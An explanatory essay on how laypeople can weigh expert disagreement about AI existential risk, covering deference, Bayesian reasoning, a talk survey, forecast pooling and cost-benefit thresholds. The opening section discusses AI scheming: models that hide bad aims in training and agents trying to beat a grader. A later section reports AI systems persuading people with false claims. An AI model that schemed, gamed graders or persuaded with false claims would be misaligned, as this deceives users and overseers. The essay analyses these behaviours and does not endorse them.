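The same three questions are useful for evaluating claims about AI unrelated to scheming, and they apply as strictly to optimistic claims as to pessimistic ones.

**What would the learning algorithm have to favour for this to be true?** A useful answer identifies the competing solutions and gives a reason to think that training reaches one of them more easily. Carlsmith does this when he weighs the extra reasoning a schemer has to do against the advantage of a simpler aim, though he can only guess at the size of each effect. Saying that there are many more bad aims than good ones doesn't answer the question, because there are also many more bad ways to add numbers, and models still learn to add. Saying that developers will train the model to behave doesn't answer it either, since models with quite different aims can behave equally well in training.

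**What would we see if the claim were false?** *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that they offer no theory that data could prove wrong. If that criticism is fair, no experiment could reassure them, and a layperson should not count each new incident as a success for their theory. People who believe in scheming are hard to prove wrong because they expect the most dangerous models to look safe, but they can still make testable predictions about earlier steps. Carlsmith suggests studying whether models understand their situation, whether they develop aims that reach beyond the current task, and whether they misbehave when a test appears to give them the chance. If capable models repeatedly did none of these things, he would have less reason to worry. Belrose and Pope should also be able to say which observation would raise their estimate well above 0.1%.

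**What has anyone tested, and on what kind of system?** It matters whether the behaviour arose by itself or the researchers put it there, whether there was a fair comparison group, and whether the result would have looked different if a rival explanation were true. An experiment that deliberately trains a model on insecure code can show that a bad lesson may spread, but not how often developers will teach one by accident. Even if thousands of messages between agents show that they were trying to beat a grader, we can't tell from those messages what the agents would do without one.

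These questions also apply to LeCun's claim about guardrails. He can partly avoid the first, because in his design people would write the objectives into the system directly. But someone would still have to check that the system interprets those objectives as its designers meant them. Until a capable system of that kind exists, nobody can test whether its guardrails hold when bypassing them would help it do its task.

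## How far your own reading of the argument should count

Someone who has worked through a technical dispute, such as whether counting an AI's possible aims shows that training will produce schemers, forms their own impression of it but still has to decide how far that impression should move their considered view. The proposed answers range from "not at all" to "almost all the way", and most are easier to follow when experts agree.

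### Letting an expert's belief replace your reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that once a layperson has good grounds to treat someone as an authority, the authority's belief should replace the layperson's own reasons. On this view, the layperson adopts the belief without weighing it against anything else they know. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows she is in a hurry, but doesn't let that affect what she does. Lackey explains this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* and then rejects it.

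The main argument for following the expert even when you disagree comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and an invented example illustrates it. Suppose that an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a layperson 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree on 42 questions out of 100, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. A layperson who always follows the expert will get 90 right, while one who trusts her own answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen by how she happens to feel, will get 80.

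Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People guess green on about three quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey answers that this shows, at most, that the layperson should side with the expert, which she could do by giving his word very heavy weight without setting her own reasons aside. She could also be right more often than the expert if she overruled him only when she knew he was wrong. If she caught a third of the cases in which she is right and he isn't, she would get 92 out of 100 right. But when they disagree, overruling him makes her more accurate than he is only if she is more than six times as likely to do it when he is wrong as when he is right. A layperson who wants to rely on her own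 judgement needs some reason to think she can tell those cases apart that well.

Replacing your own judgement with an authority's is also a problem when the authority says something absurd. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replies that the patient may then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey points out that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with other things she knows, which is the weighing that Zagzebski rules out. People in a closed group may also sincerely judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, because the leaders shaped the beliefs that members use to judge them.

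A layperson can't form a view on AI risk just by adopting what experts believe, because experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree. Choosing the better supported of their beliefs means weighing evidence.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey views experts as advisers, which makes a layperson like a jury that hears experts from both sides and must reach its own verdict.

An adviser has to be able to answer questions about their advice. Lackey imagines a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, but she knows it only because a competent colleague mentioned it, and she hasn't seen the test results. Lackey thinks she shouldn't state it flatly, because she couldn't respond if the patient challenged it. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 10% because respected colleagues do is in a similar position. Asking experts what their number is based on, and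 what would change it, is therefore useful.

This approach works much better when experts disagree, because two conflicting experts provide more evidence than one. Lackey adds that a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains the subject more clearly and listens to objections.

That is true, but how clearly people explain their views is a poor guide to who is right. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Lackey's view also leaves open how much weight to give an adviser's word, which is most of the problem on AI risk.

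### Moving to the expert consensus

Gregory Lewis, who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, defends a more definite rule called epistemic modesty. He argues that people forming a considered view should give their own impression no more weight than the impression of anyone equally well placed to judge, and almost no weight when others know far more.

He argues for this with an example in which Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees, and each has heard all of the other's reasons. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them and would settle on 60%. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, and his own impression isn't more likely to be right just because it is his, so he should settle on 60% too.

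In practice, the rule is to find the people who know most about a question and believe what they agree on. If they disagree, one should have little confidence in any answer.

Modesty helps protect against arguments that only seem decisive. Someone who has taken one economics course may think that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, then find that economists are divided. The economists all know the introductory argument, so they presumably know something else as well. Likewise, a layperson who dismisses AI risk because "we can just switch it off", or accepts it because "a smarter species always wins", should remember that experts on the other side heard that argument long ago and weren't persuaded.

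But the rule needs a way to choose the experts, and on AI risk that choice largely determines the answer. Median estimates run from 0.38% among superforecasters to 25% among leading figures in AI safety (for somewhat different outcomes and dates). In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student who studies these risks points out that safety researchers are self-selected and that many other AI researchers plainly haven't considered the arguments they attack. The student ends up with a range of 0.1% to 95% for the chance that AI causes a permanent catastrophe if it reaches human level at tasks such as long-term planning and scientific research.

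Lewis admits that choosing and weighting groups of experts can start to look like judging the question itself. Where no group clearly has better access to the truth, he thinks we should accept that we are unlikely to do better than they have. He also faces the objection that most specialists on disagreement reject views as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently give up modesty. He answers by making an exception for modesty itself, which he concedes is inelegant.

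He also mentions a milder version that is more useful here, in which the layperson works out how the considerations fit together but defers to specialists on how strong each one is. This resembles splitting the risk question into parts. A layperson can see that a takeover requires both faulty aims and a failure to correct them, but leave specialists to estimate how often training produces faulty aims.

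The student gives most weight to relevant experts who have plainly considered the other side's arguments, especially those who disagree with close colleagues. The student has also learned a lot from noticing what experts concede. In the student's reading, many sceptics about AI risk accept a good deal of what the worried side claims, and a layperson can spot such a concession more easily than a flaw in a proof.

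### The case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks modesty makes people ignore useful information. Suppose someone has practised forecasting for years and recorded the results. If she may consider only that she "thinks she reasons well", she must expect to be no more reliable than everyone else who thinks so, cranks included. She knows much more about herself than that, and he sees no reason for her to ignore it. A crank could claim to have practised too, but Yudkowsky answers that no rule of reasoning is safe from people determined to misuse it.

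He also doubts that anyone applies modesty consistently. Most people believe in God, so a modest atheist should apparently move a long way towards belief. If the atheist refuses, because most believers didn't reach their belief independently or because better-informed people tend to doubt it, the atheist is using personal judgement to decide whose opinions count. Lewis does go part of the way, and puts the probability that God exists at about 10%.

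Yudkowsky's best-known argument on the subject is in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay from 2007. Suppose that a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and that when it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance to a slippery pavement. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thinks authority works in the same way. The truth of a claim gives rise to good arguments for it, and the arguments lead experts to believe it. So the experts' belief is evidence that good arguments exist. Once a person has the full argument and understands it, the experts' belief adds very little:

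P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

Once you have read an argument, the expert's authority adds nothing if the truth influences the expert's belief only through that argument and you really can assess it. Yudkowsky says that a technical argument is just "impressive noises" to a reader who can't assess it. He also accepts that authority always counts for something, because an expert is more likely to know about contrary evidence and some steps rest on intuitions that take decades to develop. An early commenter added that people rarely publish more than a fraction of what convinced them.

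In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky says the advice fails for global warming, because so many observations bear on it that a person who tries to check them all will do even worse than one who tries to pick the right authority. By contrast, a careful layperson can check most steps of the counting argument for scheming. Estimating the overall chance of an AI catastrophe is much more like assessing global warming, so a layperson's reading should count for more on whether such an argument is valid than on how large the risk is.

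Yudkowsky doesn't recommend constant defiance either. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, disagreed for months about how to teach a class, and she turned out to be right. After that, he was reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that sloppy thinkers will find experts incompetent everywhere, whether or not the experts are. Lewis thinks this happens to good thinkers too. In his experience, even successful contrarians are wrong more often than right, though they do better than chance.

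### How well laypeople judge technical arguments

Experiments give laypeople some reason to distrust the feeling that they have understood an argument. In 2017 the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues gave laypeople science articles written for the public and others written for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims in the articles written for the public, and felt more confident in their own judgement of those claims. Simplifying an article usually means leaving out complications that would have made a reader hesitate, though the confidence may sometimes have been deserved. A clear three-page explanation of how AI systems learn could have the same effect.

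Feeling well informed is also a poor sign that the information was true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations, in most of which a person or an AI system tried to change someone's mind about a UK policy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners who heard more false claims felt they had learned a lot, as did those who heard more true ones.

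Levy draws a stronger conclusion from philosophy. He would give up on teaching laypeople to choose between experts and work on making trust in experts better placed. He argues that experts who judge a field outside their own are "trespassing" and judge it unreliably, and that laypeople who settle a dispute between experts do the same with less training. Levy thinks this applies even if they avoid the technical arguments and rely on Goldman's five cues. For example, to tell whether scientists agree because they copied each other, a layperson must know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other, which differs between neighbouring specialities. Financial interests and track records are also hard to judge, since each side accuses the other of bias and disputes its successes.

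This is a serious objection to much of what a layperson can do about AI risk. But Levy's main examples are climate change and COVID-19, where a layperson can get an answer by trusting the mainstream, whereas the mainstream is divided on AI risk. Levy also objects to laypeople settling a dispute, and they can learn something from an argument without settling anything. He grants in a footnote that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one.

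The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar position from experience. He read books by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary near-collisions, and found them convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then Velikovsky's answers to the rebuttals. He concluded that his finding an argument about ancient history convincing was almost no evidence that it was true, and went back to believing the professors. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness" and thinks it is the right response for most people on most subjects they haven't studied. The student who wrote about modesty has the same trouble with AI risk, and reports changing views depending on the latest reading.

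Alexander could defer to professors, but someone who feels the same helplessness about AI risk will find the experts divided. Complete helplessness would also lead a person to ignore a true warning. In experiments on taking advice, however, people more often give other people's answers too little weight than too much, so most of us probably need to defer more, as Alexander does.

### An evening at Harvard

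One small study measured how an hour of argument affected an audience's views on AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

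They asked the audience, before and after, a version of the question about extinction or disempowerment from Grace's survey, with the added assumption that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
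|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Before the event, people gave similar estimates whether they knew the subject well or hardly at all.

Perhaps the experienced people were better at seeing the weak points, in which case the newcomers changed their views too much. Or the experienced people may have already taken the arguments into account, so they had no new reason to change their views. The table fits both explanations, and only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer.

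Kestin and Soares calculate that the data favour a real upward shift by 3,734 to 1. They compare the 29 rises and 6 falls with what we would expect if the two were equally likely. The ratio is good evidence that the audience's views shifted, but it doesn't measure whether the new views are closer to the truth.

The sample and survey design also limit what anyone can conclude. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unusual, and half the audience didn't complete both surveys. Some may have felt pressure to give the speaker the answer he wanted, though the poll was anonymous. They chose from seven ranges, so a small change of mind could register as a jump of 20 points or not at all. No comparison audience heard an equally good sceptic, and nobody surveyed the attendees again a month later.

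### What being convinced is worth

A comparison with a good sceptic matters because being convinced is evidence only if a false claim would have been less likely to convince the same person. Suppose that a layperson gives a claim a 10% chance before reading an argument for it. If the claim is true, the argument would convince them 90% of the time. If it is false, a capable advocate would still convince them 60% of the time. The odds start at 1 to 9, and being convinced multiplies them by 90/60, or 1.5:

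1/9 × 1.5 = 1.5/9, which is a probability of about 14%

So someone who feels completely convinced should move from 10% to 14%. The feeling is much stronger than the evidence. Reading the same argument in four more articles shouldn't move them any further.

The 60% may be too low for arguments that reach the general public. Many arguments about AI circulate among specialists, and those that spread further tend to be persuasive to laypeople, whether or not they are sound.

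Failing to be convinced is also informative. It would happen 10% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so it lowers a starting probability of 10% to about 3%. This holds only for a reader who followed the argument. Someone who gave up on the second page would have done so whether or not the claim was true, and should stay at 10%.

Training in the subject can change both figures. The numbers below are again invented, and each reader starts at 10%:

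| Reader | Convinced if the claim is true | Convinced if it is false | New credence if convinced | New credence if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Has read a great deal by one side | 95% | 85% | 11% | 3.6% |
| Has taken a course that included the best objections | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Specialist | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |

Reading more from one side can make a person's conviction weaker evidence that the side is right, because they become easier to convince of anything its supporters say. Learning to reject false claims helps, so a layperson with 20 free hours would do well to spend many of them reading the strongest replies and explaining exactly where an argument would fail if it were wrong.

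Nobody knows exactly how reliably they judge technical arguments, but a layperson could get a rough idea by asking a friend to collect ten technical disputes that specialists have since settled. The layperson would read the best case for each side as it stood at the time, and write down which seemed right before looking up the answer. Someone who picks the wrong side in five of the ten should put very little weight on feeling convinced by an argument about AI.

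### When learning more is worth the effort

Study is worth the time when it could change what a person does. Suppose someone would leave their job to work on AI safety if their credence in some central claim rose above 20%, and they start at 10%. Without training, reading the argument can move them only to 14% or 2.7%, so they will stay in their job either way. With the course, they have a 36% chance (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) of being convinced by the argument, which would raise their credence to 25%, above the threshold. That chance is worth a term of study when the decision affects a whole career.

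A voter who would support safety tests for AI even at a 1% risk doesn't need to study the argument. Every result in the table is above 1%, so studying it wouldn't change their vote.

Study also helps more with some questions than with others. A term of study may be enough to learn what gradient descent does and to see why counting an AI's possible aims can mislead. It won't show how governments would behave in an emergency, and the forecasters who spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk in 2023 ended with almost the same views they started with.

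### Why people should report two numbers

Double counting can distort an average when people don't say that they have deferred to others. Suppose that Ingrid, Joel and Kamala study AI risk separately and form impressions of 30%, 6% and 6%, which average 14%. Ingrid announces her figure first. Joel respects her, so he averages her figure with his own and announces 18%. Kamala averages the two announcements with her own 6% and also announces 18%. A journalist who doesn't know that Joel and Kamala deferred then averages the three announcements and reports 22%. Ingrid's impression has two thirds of the weight in that figure instead of one third.

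The average is wrong even though everyone's estimate partly reflected their own evidence, unlike in a deference cascade, where people suppress theirs entirely. If Joel and Kamala had each said "my own impression is 6%, but allowing for what others think I would say 18%", the journalist could have worked out the 14%.

Your own impression is therefore the more useful number to share, while your considered view is usually better to act on. Keeping the two separate also leaves room for original thinkers. The economist Scott Sumner argues for his own theory in his work, because someone has to explore it, but says that if he were dictator he would follow the consensus. An AI researcher could likewise spend years on an argument that the risk is 90% and still plan their life around 15%.

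### Asking an AI system to explain the dispute

Many laypeople will now take their questions to a chatbot, which gives them much better access to the technical material than they had a few years ago. They can ask what a term means, have a paper's main step explained three ways, and ask for the best reply to each point, all without embarrassment.

The company that makes the system may also have an interest in the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the makers of persuasive AI could choose which positions their models argue for. A user can't easily tell whether training has biased an explanation of AI risk in either direction.

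In the experiments, AI systems changed people's views more than any group of humans did. They beat 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours on average, by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, that number fell to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Knowing more about the issue beforehand reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders only from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

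These systems were instructed to persuade people about policies, so the figures don't show what happens when someone asks for a neutral explanation of inductive bias. But a more skilful persuader is more likely to convince people of false claims, which brings the 60% in the earlier example closer to the 90% and makes being convinced weaker evidence that a claim is true. A layperson can guard against this by asking for only the two or three claims that matter most, checking them elsewhere, and having another company's system argue the opposite case.

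Waiting helps too. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who feels ready to change career after an evening with a chatbot could write down their credence that night and reconsider the question several months later.

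## Combining the estimates and deciding while experts still disagree

After all these checks, a layperson usually still has several estimates from people worth hearing and no good reason to discard any. Pooling combines these probabilities into one using a stated formula. On AI risk, different formulas can give very different answers.

### Three averages of the same opinions

Suppose three experts give 1%, 10% and 50% for the same outcome by the same date. The median is 10%. The arithmetic mean is

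(1% + 10% + 50%) ÷ 3 = 20.3%

The third formula averages odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

∛(1/99 × 1/9 × 1) = 0.104

Odds of 0.104 to 1 are a probability of 9.4%.

| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
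| 1%, 10% and 50% | 10% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| The same, with two more experts at 1% and 50% | 10% | 22.4% | 9.3% |
| The lowest expert says 0.01% instead of 1% | 10% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| The highest expert says 99% instead of 50% | 10% | 36.7% | 32.5% |

Adding two experts hardly changes any of the figures, but switching from the odds to the mean more than doubles the answer. Surveying more people would not remove that difference, because it comes from how much the experts disagree.

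The median is useful, as in the surveys, because one extreme answer can't move it far. But it doesn't show how much the answers differ, and would still be 10% if the three had been 9%, 10% and 11%.

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the three experts has the correct probability but has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the overall chance of disaster is 20.3%. Another advantage of the mean is that if every expert splits their total between extinction and disempowerment, the means of the two parts sum to the mean of the totals, which the other formulas don't guarantee.

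The advantage of pooling odds is that the result is the same whether experts account for new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose an incident doubles everyone's odds of disaster, so that the experts now say 2%, 18% and 67%. Pooling their new odds gives 17%, and so does doubling the old pooled odds. By contrast, the mean of the new probabilities is 29%, but doubling the odds implied by the old mean gives 34%. The disadvantage of pooling odds is that very low estimates have enormous influence. A single estimate of 0% makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the other experts say.

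Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argues that "means are misleading" when a chain of conditional probabilities is uncertain by several factors of ten. If ten accounts of how AI works are equally likely, and the risk is 0.1% on nine of them and 90% on the tenth, the mean is 9.1% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.25%. The lower figure better describes a typical account, but someone who doesn't know which account is true faces a 9.1% chance of disaster, so that is the number to use for a decision. In the discussion of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates defends the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepts that there is a reasonable argument for simple means too.

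None of these formulas works when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 10%, and each finds different evidence that triples the odds. Each ends at 25%, so any average of their figures is 25%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and reach 50%. Experts on AI risk share much of their evidence, so a layperson would rarely be justified in moving that far beyond the average.

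When nobody knows whether the experts disagree because they hold rival theories or because they each read the same evidence with some error, it makes sense to calculate all three averages. If all three lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter which one is used.

### Earning weight on test questions

All three formulas give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which he set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, and those who do well get more weight on the questions being studied.

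For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the true value is lower. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and the middle, 45% between the middle and the high, and 5% above the high. Cooke measures how far the results depart from this pattern:

mismatch = 2 × N × sum of [s × ln(s ÷ p)]

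N is the number of questions, and the sum runs over the four bands. For each band, s is the share of true values that fell there and p is the share that should have. The expert's calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do this badly or worse.

Suppose Petra and Luis each answer ten questions. The true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across Petra's bands, which gives her a mismatch of 0.9 and a score of about 0.83. Across Luis's bands they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3. He is overconfident, since six of the ten true values lie outside his ranges, which should have held nine. His mismatch is 15 and his score is about 0.002.

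Cooke multiplies this by a second score, which rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving ranges too wide to be useful. People whose calibration is below a chosen cut-off get no weight. Without a cut-off, Petra would still have about 150 times Luis's weight, even if his ranges were three times as informative as hers.

This works well when the test questions resemble the real one. An engineer who has estimated the failure rates of many valves can reasonably earn weight on the failure rate of a new valve. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody has a comparable record of estimating it. The nearest questions are about AI benchmarks, spending and security incidents, and accuracy on those has so far helped little in identifying who judges the danger well. In FRI's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so a test of that kind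 would have given the two groups similar weights.

Cooke's method is more promising for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. These forecasts resolve every few months, so people can earn weight by making accurate ones. That weight shouldn't carry over to the other parts of the risk question.

### The case against using the numbers at all

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no formula can make these estimates reliable. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of forecasts when the forecasters can't explain the numbers to the people the restrictions would burden, but they don't object to forecasting itself.

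Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to count. A scientist can use a well-tested model, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids should hit from thousands of small impacts, but no such model exists for technology and politics. The third way is to rely on a forecaster's personal judgement, but forecasters disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

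Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record wouldn't help much, because ordinary scores can't detect people who overestimate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

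That figure assumes the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects each of them separately. If they predict the same events, most of the luck cancels out. A rough calculation then gives about 80,000 forecasts, including about 800 on events with less than a 1% chance. That is far fewer than a trillion, but still many more than anyone has made about dangers resembling an AI takeover.

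Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. And under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster is safer choosing a higher number. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence of which way the estimates are wrong. They would also trust superforecasters over AI experts, but later tournament results don't support that, least of all on AI.

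Policymakers may also interpret the numbers differently from how forecasters intend them. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, and that policymakers then take only a vague fear from them.

They have kept to this position since. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they add that we know as little about the effects of policies as about the risk, and sometimes can't tell whether a policy would help or harm. But in a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and says he is glad that people research them.

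Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, is harsher about the forecasts, calling them "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He and his colleagues examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They found that each route would require human action and face great obstacles, but they could not rule any of them out.

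### Refusing to give a number

A legislature that declines to estimate the risk still makes an implicit judgement about it when it votes. If a measure would be worth its cost at any risk above 1%, and the members reject it as too costly, they are acting as if the risk were below 1%. They may have good reasons for that judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to make existential risk worse. Replying on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

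*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the numbers for a different reason. People who state probabilities can be held to them later, whereas someone who says that AI "could pose serious risks" can't be shown to be wrong. This argument is strong for forecasts of the next few years but weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody could score them.

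Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that legislators can vote without estimating a probability. A court can refuse to convict without estimating the chance of guilt to the nearest percent, because the law puts the burden on the prosecution. A legislature could likewise ask supporters of a restriction to meet a standard of proof. But it would still have to decide how high to set that standard, which should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

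Geoffrey Hinton has expressed both attitudes. On 9 September 2026, the BBC asked him about Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. The presenter asked if he meant it, and he said yes.

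The two halves are consistent, because the first is about the lack of a method and the second means only that what we know doesn't exclude 10%. It presumably doesn't exclude 3% or 25% either. Hinton went further, saying it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see what rules out 1%, which is more than the superforecasters gave. He may have meant that it would be foolish to rely on the risk being that low, not that the evidence rules it out.

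Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, objected in September that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'*, 2026). That is fair, and Hinton had himself called his figure a gut feeling. But NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports Huang's own estimate as a 0% chance that AI destroys the world by 2030. That isn't a scientific result either, although a low figure is easier to defend because his estimate covers a shorter period than Hinton's.

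Hinton then told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious might happen. The Chinese news site ifeng reports his comparison with a car, which you wouldn't get into if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Used like this, the 10% is a claim that the risk is high enough to act on, and whether that is true depends on the action.

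### When a measure is worth its cost

The usual test compares the harm that a measure would prevent, on average, with what it costs:

probability × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

Take a measure that costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. It passes if

probability × 0.1 × 1,000 > 1

which is any probability above 1%. An expert who gives the disaster 2% should support the measure, since it prevents 2 units of harm for 1. So should one who gives it 17%. They can go on disagreeing about the risk for the rest of their lives without holding up the vote. An expert at 0.1% should oppose the measure, because on that view it prevents only a tenth of a unit.

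These three experts' median is 2%, their mean is 6.4%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.6%. All three averages pass the test, so someone who saw only the averages would not learn that one expert thinks the measure is a waste of money.

A threshold requires less precise evidence than an exact estimate, because people need only decide whether the risk is above or below 1%. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasting records are useless in that region, since a forecaster who can't tell 1% from one in a million can still score well. Expensive measures have higher thresholds, so their supporters must show a larger risk, while very cheap ones may pass even on a sceptic's estimate. If the same measure had a cost of 0.05, its threshold would be 0.05%, and the expert who puts the risk at 0.1% should support it too.

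Experts who agree on the risk can still want different measures. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Yoshua Bengio wants limits on releasing models that can evade control, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a complete stop to the training of superhuman systems. These proposals differ in cost and how much risk they would remove, so an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

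### When the loss is enormous

The calculation breaks down if the loss is large enough. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, and could put it at a trillion units instead of 1,000. The threshold for the same measure then falls to

1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000,000,000,000) = 1 in 100 billion

No evidence about AI could show the risk is lower than that, so the measure passes whatever anyone learns, as does every other measure that someone claims might help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they would give up for it.

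The same enormous loss also counts against a measure that might backfire. A one-in-a-billion chance that a law makes extinction more likely may outweigh all its ordinary benefits, and the decision then depends on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. An adviser can avoid this by counting only people alive today, or by ignoring any result that depends on probabilities too small for evidence to affect. Both are choices about values or method, and the adviser should say which one they made.

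Limiting the loss doesn't make caution free. Suppose that the measure is a licence for training powerful models. If the worried experts are right about where the danger comes from, it removes a tenth of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one leak or one shared flaw could do great damage, and leave defenders without good tools. If they are right, the licence might add a tenth to the risk. Someone who gives the first view 60% and the second 40% should expect the licence to remove

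0.6 × 10% − 0.4 × 10% = 2%

of the risk, and the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. The experts at 2% and 17% no longer agree. At even odds between the two views, no level of risk would justify the licence.

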